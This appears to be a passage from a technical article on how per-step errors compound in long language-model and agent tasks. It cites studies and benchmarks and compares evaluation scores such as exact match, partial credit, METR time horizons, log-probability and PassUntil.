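Sinha and colleagues estimate the number of steps a model can complete as ln(s)/ln(p), where s is the required success rate for the whole task and p is the accuracy on each step. For a success rate of 50%, a model needs a per-step accuracy of 50% to complete one step, 71% for two, 84% for four, 92% for eight, 96% for 16, 98% for 32 and 99% for 64. Each doubling of the length takes a smaller gain in accuracy, from 21 points for the first to about one point for the last. Per-step scores can therefore understate progress, because they would seem to level off while the length of task the model could complete kept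 doubling.

The formula assumes that p stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They ran the task on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

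All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted clearly longer before their first mistake than smaller ones, although a single-turn test would have shown hardly any difference between most of them.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline doesn't come from counting one mistake repeatedly. They considered two explanations: models may get worse as the conversation grows longer, or they may err more when the conversation contains their own errors. To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong.

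Both explanations were partly right. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the history contained more wrong answers, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It breaks the independence assumption and makes long tasks harder than p^L predicts, because one mistake raises the chance of the next.

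Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models without this mode, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for models that reason at every step, although Sinha and colleagues also report it in agents on more realistic tests, such as web shopping.

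They then gave reasoning models from 2025 many words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the error rate per step implied by this length, assuming that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

| Model | Longest sum at 80% accuracy | Wrong steps per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1.0 |
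| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 steps | 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 18.6 |

GPT-5 managed a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their per-step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 500 single steps, they would be expected to differ by about one mistake. The 18-fold difference matters to anyone with long lists to add, and a per-step percentage would hide it. The task is artificial, though, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks.

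### Chains that fail more often than the product predicts

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested the product rule on school mathematics by linking GSM8K problems so that each one uses the previous answer. In their example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour for 50 minutes, which makes $10. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and a girl who has half the price and receives $45 from her family still needs $5. Finally, a man who writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week writes 1,040 pages a year. If the model's first answer is $12, the pay for a full hour, the second answer becomes $15 and the last one 3,120 pages.

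Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, a small model, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two problems and 56.8% of chains of three. It actually solved 35.1% and 20.1%. For chains of five, it solved 3.6%, compared with a predicted 39%.

Motwani and colleagues explain the shortfall by adding a second factor to the product. The chance that the first j problems are all right becomes

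s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}

where p is the accuracy on single problems and σ_j is the reliability of skills that only longer chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate results. For chains of two, the figures give σ₂ = 0.351 / 0.828² ≈ 0.51. In other words, the model solved only about half as many chains as its skill at single problems would suggest.

The shortfall doesn't prove that one error causes another, because linking also changes the problems. The model has to read a longer prompt, work out "ten times Answer #1" and sometimes calculate with unusual numbers. A low σ may partly reflect these changes.

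The training experiments give better evidence that chaining is a separate skill. The table compares the original model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. One version practised only single problems, and the other practised chains that gradually grew to five problems. The predictions in brackets assume independent errors.

| Training | Single problems | Chains of two | Chains of three |
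|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% (68.5%) | 20.1% (56.8%) |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% (75.3%) | 21.4% (65.4%) |
| Chains of up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% (73.9%) | 36.4% (63.5%) |

The two trained versions are almost equally good at single problems, but they differ by 21 points on chains of two. Compounding can't explain this gap, because the version with slightly lower single-problem accuracy did far better on chains. A researcher who assumed that the whole-chain score only magnifies small per-step gains would have dismissed a real improvement. The result also limits the optimistic reading of Sinha and colleagues' formula, since a four-point gain in accuracy on single problems came with a gain of only two points on chains of two. Motwani and colleagues found gains from chain training in two other small models, but they didn't test large ones.

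### Episodes that succeed despite mismatched steps

A navigation experiment seems to contradict the product rule in the opposite direction. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture taken in a simulated home and asked them to move until their view matched it. At each step the model chooses one of nine actions, such as moving 25 centimetres, turning 45 degrees or stopping. It succeeds only if it stops at exactly the right spot, facing the right way.

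One of Li and colleagues' models, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with additional training, chose the same action as an expert planner in 72.1% of single-step tests. They estimate that an episode takes roughly 30 decisions. If success required all 30 to match the planner's choices, the model would succeed in about one episode in 18,000. It actually succeeded in 9.4% of 500 episodes.

Most of this discrepancy comes from counting too many steps. In a single room, an episode can last up to 30 actions, but the shortest route takes only 2 to 8, plus the decision to stop. In a home with several rooms, the limit is 40 actions and the shortest route takes 10 to 20, plus the decision to stop. The table applies the product rule to these shorter lengths. The two observed rates in each row are for target views with many objects and with few.

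| Setting | Actions needed, including the stop | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 3 to 9 | 5% to 37% | 20.8% and 12.8% |
| Several rooms | 11 to 21 | 0.1% to 3% | 1.6% and 2.4% |

The observed rates fall within the predicted ranges, so the 9.4% is only weak evidence that the model recovers from its mistakes. It is also weak evidence that errors are independent, because at least two departures from the assumptions may offset each other. First, the model can differ from the planner and still succeed. The planner returns a single shortest route, but stepping forward and then left reaches the same spot as stepping left and then forward, and a wrong turn takes only one action to undo. Second, the single-step tests used situations from the planner's own routes. Once the model strays from such a route, it faces situations its training didn't prepare it for, and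 its accuracy there is probably lower. Li and colleagues attribute the low success rate to small errors that accumulate and to the model never having learned to recover.

The 72.1% comes from a model that Li and colleagues rewarded for matching the planner one step at a time. This training lowered its success on whole episodes from 24.8% to 9.4%. They don't report single-step accuracy before the training, so we can't tell how far the two scores diverged. But a developer who watched only the single-step reward might not have noticed the drop in whole-episode success.

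When whole tasks succeed less often than the product of the per-step success rates predicts, as in the mathematics chains, it is probably because mistakes lead to more mistakes or because the whole task needs a skill that single steps don't test. When they succeed more often, the model may recover from mistakes, some mismatches may be harmless, or the mistakes may be concentrated in a few hard tasks. Drawing either conclusion requires knowing the right number of steps, which nobody knows for realistic work.

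*OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a version of the original OSWorld benchmark and 20.6% of the new ones. The original tasks take people about two minutes, and the new ones take a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long. If a new task were equivalent to 48 original tasks that all had to succeed, the predicted success rate would be 0.835^48, or 0.02%. Measured in the agent's own actions, the new tasks are only about 11 times as long, which gives a prediction of about 15%. The choice of unit changes the prediction by a factor of several hundred, though neither calculation is a proper test because the new tasks are also more complicated.

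### Partial credit for agents

Several benchmarks from 2026 report both full completion and partial credit. The new OSWorld tasks include partial credit because a pass-or-fail score treats an agent that makes no progress the same as one that misses only a final check. The 108 tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The software applies these to the final state of the computer, whatever route the agent took.

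The table combines results from three papers. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the official scores for the Claude and GPT models, and *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives those for Alibaba's model. The last column follows from the other two columns, since a completed task earns full credit.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial credit | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
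| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Opus 4.8's unfinished tasks earned only 43% of the available credit on average, so fewer than half of them can have earned 90% or more. Many failures were therefore far from complete, and the gap between 20.6% and 54.8% should not be taken to mean that the agent usually misses just one detail. Successes on checkpoints within the same task are also evidently positively correlated, so the product rule does not apply. If each checkpoint had an independent 54.8% chance of success, the agent would complete a task with 27 checkpoints less than once in ten million attempts.

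*OSWorld 2.0* reports that full completion drops towards zero on the longest tasks while partial credit stays high. The agents usually handled single actions well, but failed because they lost track of constraints, overlooked information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped verification. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

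The two scores can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but five points behind on full completion. With 108 tasks, five points is about six tasks, so the order is uncertain. A clearer case comes from WeaveBench, a set of 114 long tasks for which Ma and colleagues list both a pass rate and a mean score. In the same agent software, GPT-5.4 passed 22.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 33.3%, or about 12 more tasks, although their mean scores were almost identical (0.465 and 0.466).

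Scoring only full completion can also make an improvement look larger. Ma and colleagues built software that divides a long task among a manager that chooses the next subtask, an executor that carries it out without seeing the earlier history, and an auditor that inspects the result but can't change it. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the pass rate on WeaveBench rose 29 points, from 51.8% to 80.7%, while the mean score rose 13 points, from 0.702 to 0.835. The improvements are closer in relative terms, since the share of failed tasks fell by 60% and the share of missing credit by 45%.

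*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 200 web tasks, such as planning a trip across several sites. Each task has about six requirements, and a model judges each one separately.

| Agent | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% |
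| Qwen-3.5-4B | 42.9% | 10.7% |

Sonnet 4.6 leads the small Qwen model by only 7 points in average score, but it completes almost three times as many tasks. A buyer who compared only the averages might consider the two nearly interchangeable. Part of the Qwen model's score presumably comes from meeting the easier requirements, which helps a user little if the task is unfinished.

Jang and colleagues also checked how well different scores agree with human judgments on 120 of Opus 4.6's attempts. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.51 when a model gave a single verdict on the whole attempt, 0.79 when it judged each requirement separately, and 0.85 for the all-or-nothing score that counts a task as complete only if every requirement is met. An all-or-nothing score can therefore be trustworthy if the evaluator builds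 it from specific checks.

Partial credit also has a weakness, since someone has to decide which checkpoints to include and how much each is worth. OSWorld gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the software checks only the stops along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. OSWorld reports searching for such loopholes by hand and with adversarial tests, and also looking for correct solutions that the checks would reject.

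### Time horizons and the required success rate

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports success on long tasks as a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model has a chosen chance of success, usually 50%. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long human experts take to complete various tasks, then estimate how the model's chance of success depends on that time. According to Ma and colleagues, METR has found that the horizon of advanced agents doubles roughly every seven months, and about every four months for recent models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

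A time horizon, like the number of steps in Sinha and colleagues' formula, can grow rapidly when performance at each step improves slightly. It also isn't capped at 100% like a percentage score, so it can keep growing after a model has mastered all the short tasks.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate that the evaluator requires. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the model had a constant chance of error per minute of human work, the horizons would be related by

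horizon at success rate s = horizon at 50% × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

For GPT-5, this predicts 44 minutes at 80% success, 21 minutes at 90% and 2 minutes at 99%. The measured figure at 80% is 25 minutes, well below the predicted 44, so GPT-5's success rate declined more gradually with task length than a constant error rate would imply. It failed more of the short tasks than expected, given how many long ones it completed. This would happen if some short tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to their length.

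A 50% horizon is a poor guide for someone who needs reliable work. Two models with the same 50% horizon could have quite different 80% horizons, and a user who can't check the results may need 99%. Choosing 50% makes trends easier to measure, because the estimate depends on tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. An evaluator would need hundreds of attempts to distinguish a 99% success rate from 97% or 98%.

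Human completion times add uncertainty too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

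### Short questions that a model must always get right

Compounding also affects short tasks when a user needs the right answer every time. A company that uses a model in an automated process may give it thousands of easy questions, and one wrong answer can stop the process or go unnoticed.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of reliability at Google. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored the answers under three rules, with these results for the best five:

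| Rule | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one of four tries correct within a group | 100% |
| Consistently correct across repeated tries and related versions | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The same models therefore look perfect, nearly perfect or noticeably unreliable, depending on the rule. The any-of-four rule hides occasional failures that the consistency rule reveals. Repeated attempts similarly make rare harmful answers look common in safety tests. Across all 18 models, scores under the two rules differed by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

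Compounding could account for most of the drop among the best models. If the consistency rule amounts to four correct answers in a row, a single-try accuracy of 96% to 98% predicts a score of 85% to 92% with independent errors, close to the observed range. The 86% score would then show how an error rate of about 3% affects someone who needs four right answers, and the drop from about 97% wouldn't be evidence of a separate defect in the models' consistency.

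Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrongly in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and neither figure estimates how often these models fail on everyday questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on those questions than on text and symbols.

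## Choosing and reporting a better score

An evaluator who doubts an exact-match result can often compute a graded score for the same model and questions. The common graded scores measure different things, and each can be misleading on some tasks.

| Score | What it measures | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token accuracy under teacher forcing | Share of next tokens the model gets right after a correct start | A reference answer and the model's top choice at each position | Misses errors that spread, and counts trivial and decisive tokens alike |
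| Token edit distance | Number of corrections the output needs | A reference answer and the output | Treats a useless near miss as nearly right |
| Log-probability, summed or averaged | Probability of the reference answer | Token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide | Depends on how the reference answer is worded |
| Brier score | Squared gap between the model's probabilities and the outcome | A fixed set of options | Can improve when probability only moves among wrong options |
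| Graded numerical error | Distance from the correct number | An output that software can read as a number | Depends on the unit and ignores what an error costs |

### Trivial and decisive tokens

Suppose the correct answer is a 20-token medical instruction containing the word "not", and a model gets every token right except that one. Its per-token accuracy is 95% and its edit distance is 1, but its instruction means the opposite of the correct one.

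*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much four open models rely on decisive words. It compares their perplexity, which rises as a model gives the text a lower probability, on pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If a model prefers the first sentence because of its grammar, most of the difference in perplexity should come from the decisive last word. On two sets of grammar examples, the decisive words explained at most half of the difference, although accuracy on one set was high. Part of the remainder is unavoidable, because changing a word also changes the probabilities of the words after it.

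An average over all tokens may mostly reflect tokens that matter little to the answer. Before the test, an evaluator can mark the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct, then report their accuracy separately. This is easy when the answer is a name or a sum, but Prins and colleagues note that recognising a stereotype, for example, may depend on the whole sentence.

Edit distance has a similar weakness because it ignores the numerical size of an error. In an example from Berti and colleagues, the answer 2,724 is one edit from the correct sum, 9,724, but 7,000 too low. This matters if the score is meant to measure how close the answer is to the correct sum, but much less if it is meant to measure how many columns the model added correctly.

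### Wording and log-probability

Log-probability can detect very small changes, but it measures the probability of one particular string. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" may both be right, yet they compete for the same limited probability. If the reference answer is "computer" and a model gives "PC" a probability of 0.5 and "computer" 0.3, the log-probability is −1.2, even though the model gave correct answers a total probability of 0.8. For multiple-choice questions, the paper proposes adjusting each option's score for how likely that wording is in the task generally.

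According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the competition can't change the model's choice if the total probability of all strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With options at 0.60 and 0.25, the other strings share at most 0.15, which is less than the gap of 0.35. With options at 0.10 and 0.08, they could share as much as 0.82, and counting synonyms of the second option might put it ahead.

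A model can often produce the same string from different token sequences, each with its own probability. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer allows "123" as one, two or three tokens. Scoring only the usual tokenization therefore gives a lower bound on the string's probability.

Tokenizers also distort averages. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions for the same text, and each one tends to be harder. *Byte Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

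bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × (average loss per token / ln 2)

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.0 nats per token and averages 4 bytes per token, while another has a loss of 2.3 nats per token and averages 5 bytes. The second model's loss is higher per token but lower per byte, at 0.66 bits compared with 0.72 for the first.

### Numbers that are nearly right

A graded numerical error needs only the output, so it also works for closed models. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, collected 3,434 questions about dates and durations from two existing benchmarks and tested six open models on them. For durations they used a percentage error, averaged over the questions:

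error = 100% × |answer − correct answer| / (|answer| + |correct answer|)

In one of their examples, the correct answers to two questions are 8 hours and 3 hours. One model answers 8 and 5, and another answers 24 and 3. Both score 50% on exact match, but the first model's average error is 12.5% and the second's is 25%.

Llama 3.3 70B came first by exact match, and Qwen2.5 14B came first by percentage error. Llama 3.3 made some enormous mistakes, such as answering that the Ingenuity helicopter took 0.057 days to reach Mars, when the correct answer was 418 days. The two scores still ranked the results similarly overall, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.92 in magnitude on the two benchmarks.

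On one benchmark, 49% of the wrong answers were off by exactly one, but partial credit isn't always the right way to handle such errors. If a question gives only a person's birth year, two ages may be correct, and the answer key should accept both. When only one answer is correct, an error of one can still matter, since a date that is a day late can cause someone to miss a deadline.

The percentage error also treats errors of equal size differently. If the correct answer is 8 hours, answers of 1 hour and 15 hours are both off by 7, but their percentage errors are 78% and 30%. The formula would be nearly useless for calendar years, since answering 2018 instead of 2009 gives an error of 0.2%.

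Abbood and colleagues therefore added a second score, which scales each error by how much the correct answers vary. This changed the ranking considerably, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from last place to second. The new ranking deserves caution because the published formula divides each error by the distance between that question's correct answer and the average correct answer in the same unit, so an error counts for more when the correct answer is close to that average. In one example, a nine-year mistake about a racing driver's first championship received a scaled error of 5.12, which implies a divisor of only 1.8 years. When a task has a natural tolerance, such as a delivery window, the share of answers within that tolerance is easier to interpret than either score.

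### The per-token equivalent

An evaluator can also keep exact match and report what it implies for single tokens. If the exact-match score is q and every answer has L tokens,

per-token equivalent = q^(1/L)

Suppose a model gets 72 of 200 answers right, and each answer has 20 tokens. Exact match is 36%, and the per-token equivalent is 0.36^(1/20), or 95.0%. The 95% confidence interval for exact match runs from about 30% to 43%. Converting both ends the same way gives 94.1% to 95.9%. The second interval looks much narrower, but it comes from the same 200 answers and carries the same information.

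The interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for dependence between the model's errors or for differences in question difficulty, and a larger test won't fix either problem. An evaluator who has the outputs can check the equivalent against measured per-token accuracy.

The formula fails when no answer is right, because it then gives 0% for any answer length. A model with a true exact-match rate of 1.5% would get none of 200 answers right about 5% of the time. At 20 tokens per answer, the per-token equivalent of 1.5% is 81%, so the evaluator should report "below 81%" instead of 0%.

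Answers of different lengths cause another error. Suppose half the answers have 5 tokens and half have 50, and an ablation lowers per-token accuracy from 95% to 90%. Exact match falls from 43% to 30%. Using the average length of 27.5 tokens, the formula gives per-token equivalents of 96.9% and 95.7%, so the fall looks only a quarter as large as it is. The evaluator can instead find the value of p that satisfies

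q = average of p^L over all the answers, each with its own length L

Only one value of p fits, because the right-hand side rises steadily with p. If there are enough answers, reporting results for each length separately is better still. If the models being compared use different tokenizers, L should count a unit they share, such as digits or characters.

### Measuring very low success rates

When exact match is zero, the evaluator can sample more answers. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, the method for measuring tiny success rates that came up in the dispute over emergent abilities. PassUntil samples answers to each question until r of them pass. If this takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K, so two passes in 40,000 samples give 0.005%. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at a limit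 such as 100,000 samples.

When r is this small, the estimate is noisy and, on average, too high. If the true success rate is 0.1% and sampling stops at the first pass, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because a lucky early pass produces a very large estimate. For r of 2 or more, the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the success rate of the largest. Using a separate curve for each question, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% on a set of coding problems, and the measured rate was 5.990%. On a test that asks for a film title from a row of emojis, they predicted 0.31% against a measured 0.26%, an overestimate of about a fifth.

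The method works only if guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option question, guessing alone would score 25%, which would hide a small improvement. Even in the film test, Hu and colleagues had to remove titles that are common words, such as "it".

Better measurement didn't make every task predictable. On five of eight tasks that asked models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt, success rose faster with model size than Hu and colleagues' formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes didn't succeed once in 100,000 samples. They prove that compounding can't explain the acceleration. If each step of a task follows the formula at its own rate, the whole task improves ever more slowly relative to the formula, because the slowest-improving step increasingly limits it.

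Later methods try to get similar information from fewer samples. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate how success rates vary across questions, spending most of the samples on the hardest ones. They use this to predict how many questions a model will solve at least once in a large number of tries. With 10,000 samples in total, they came closer than earlier methods to the results from 10,000 samples per question. A common earlier method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of tries. Kazdan and colleagues object that all the points come from the same samples, and that a trend over a few tries may not continue. Their own method assumes that each try at a question has the same chance of success, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from failed attempts.

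Krajewski and colleagues added the number of tries to their formula for predicting accuracy from training compute. On coding problems, they found that extra tries helped more, on a logarithmic scale, when a model had more training compute.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to measure how likely a request is to produce a rare harmful answer. The probability of one fixed harmful answer takes little compute to calculate, but it may differ greatly from the chance of any answer useful to an attacker. The probability of a key word within that answer takes equally little compute, but it assumes that the attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. Repeated sampling comes closest to the real risk and takes the most compute. Jones, Tong and colleagues used the first two measures on 900 requests to predict the highest probability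 among 90,000. In their forecasts about misuse, 86% of predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but a simple count would have given an estimate of zero if none of the 900 requests had produced a harmful answer.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In forecasting, probabilities are calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Only some scores encourage truthful probabilities. Suppose a model is right on 70% of one kind of question. The table gives its average score if it states 70% confidence and if it exaggerates to 100%.

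| Score | Model states 70% | Model states 100% | Better score for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.30 | Truthful model |
| Log-probability of what happened | −0.61 | Minus infinity | Truthful model |
| Probability of what happened | 0.58 | 0.70 | Exaggerating model |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | Neither |

The probability a model gives to the right answer is a continuous score, but unlike the Brier score and log-probability, it rewards overconfidence. Good calibration alone proves little about a model's ability, because a model that can't tell four options apart is still perfectly calibrated if it gives each one 25% and the correct option is random.

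Experimenters also use "calibrate" to mean comparing an effect with a known reference. For an ablation, the reference might be the removal of random components, a disturbance of matched size, or a second task with answers of the same length.

Adjusting for the size of a disturbance can reverse a result. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many separate features. Noël switched features off one at a time and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. The rarest features of a trained autoencoder had 0.68 times the effect of equally rare features from a random one. After Noël divided each effect by the size of the disturbance, the ratio was 1.69. Noël recommends the adjusted ratio, which compares disturbances of equal size, but a researcher who wants to know how much the model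 relies on a feature also needs the unadjusted effect of removing it.

### One ablation under four scores

Suppose a researcher removes an attention head from a model and tests the model on two tasks, with 500 questions each. In one task it writes the year of an event, which takes 4 tokens, and in the other it copies a 24-token serial number. These figures are invented.

| Score | Years, before and after | Fall | Serial numbers, before and after | Fall |
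|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 93% and 76% | 17 points | 80% and 56% | 24 points |
| Per-token equivalent | 98.2% and 93.4% | 4.8 points | 99.1% and 97.6% | 1.5 points |
| Per-token accuracy, teacher forcing | 98.0% and 93.0% | 5.0 points | 99.0% and 97.0% | 2.0 points |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.08 and −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.04 and −0.11 | 0.07 |

A researcher who looked only at exact match would probably conclude that the head matters more for serial numbers, but the other three scores suggest that it matters more for years. Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them would reverse the order again, because a serial number has six times as many tokens as a year. The sum would fall by 0.64 for years and 1.68 for serial numbers.

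To compare equal lengths, the researcher can group the years in sixes and count a group as correct only if all six are right. Each group then has 24 tokens, like a serial number. If errors on different questions are independent, the share of correct groups falls from 65% to 19%, a much larger drop than for serial numbers. So the claim that serial numbers depend more on the head does not hold.

The evidence only partly supports the opposite claim, that the error rate rises more for years than for serial numbers. Under teacher forcing, it rises 3.5-fold for years and threefold for serial numbers, a small difference. The exact-match scores imply a wider gap, about 3.7-fold against 2.6-fold, but with 500 questions per task, that gap is less than two standard errors.

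Now suppose the researcher also removes 100 other heads, one at a time, from the same layer and neighbouring layers. In 95 of the 100 cases, the average log-probability falls by less than 0.05 for years and by less than 0.09 for serial numbers. The original head's effect on years (0.16) is well outside the usual range, but its effect on serial numbers (0.07) is within it. The data therefore support a special role for the head in writing years but not in copying serial numbers.

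The 24-point fall still matters to anyone who uses the damaged model to copy serial numbers.

### Matching the score to the claim

The choice of main score depends on the claim being made. Evaluators can make any result easier to reinterpret by publishing the number of questions, the answer lengths, the decoding method and, where possible, the outputs.

A researcher who wants to know what a component does should start with a continuous score. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree. For longer answers, the average log-probability over the whole answer is a reasonable starting point, and the researcher can add the worst-token loss to support a claim that the model carries out a complete procedure. The researcher should then compare the effect with the effects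 of random interventions of similar size, and state where in the text it was measured. Noël found that pairs of published autoencoders for the same model picked the same token for at most 48% of their matched features, so two studies may measure similar features in different places. Exact match can come last, to check whether a proposed circuit does the task.

**Forecast.** A forecaster should test the fitted curve on a model left out of the fit and report the error in the score people care about. A smooth or stable relationship isn't enough. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) predicted how often the largest Pythia model would solve school mathematics problems. One formula used the probability that smaller models assigned to the reference solutions. Its constants barely changed even when the fit included only models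 with about a hundred-thousandth of the largest model's compute. The constants of a second formula, based on compute, stabilized only when the fit included models within a factor of roughly 100 of the largest model's compute. Overall, however, the two formulas predicted about equally well. If the smaller models all score zero, the forecaster should first measure their success rates by repeated sampling.

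To compare two models, an evaluator should give them the same questions and, if their tokenizers differ, score them per byte or character. The evaluator also needs to know how much scores vary by chance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the ARC Challenge score of a one-billion-parameter model varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 saved checkpoints, so a one-point lead could easily disappear if training stopped slightly earlier. The paper divides the spread of scores between models by the variation within a training run. On benchmarks with a higher ratio, small models' results better predicted which training data would work best for larger models. The paper recommends replacing accuracy with a score such as perplexity where this improves the ratio. If exact match and the continuous score rank two models differently, the evaluator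 should report both rankings.

**Fitness for use.** A buyer needs to know how often the model gets the whole answer right, at the lengths, decoding settings and number of tries the job will use. Partial credit is useful if somebody will check and finish the work. Suppose a company can accept one wrong invoice total in 100. To be 95% confident that the model meets this limit, it would need to test about 300 invoices and find no wrong totals. If each total had 20 tokens and errors were independent, the model would need a per-token accuracy of about 99.95%. At 99.9%, it would get about two totals in 100 wrong.
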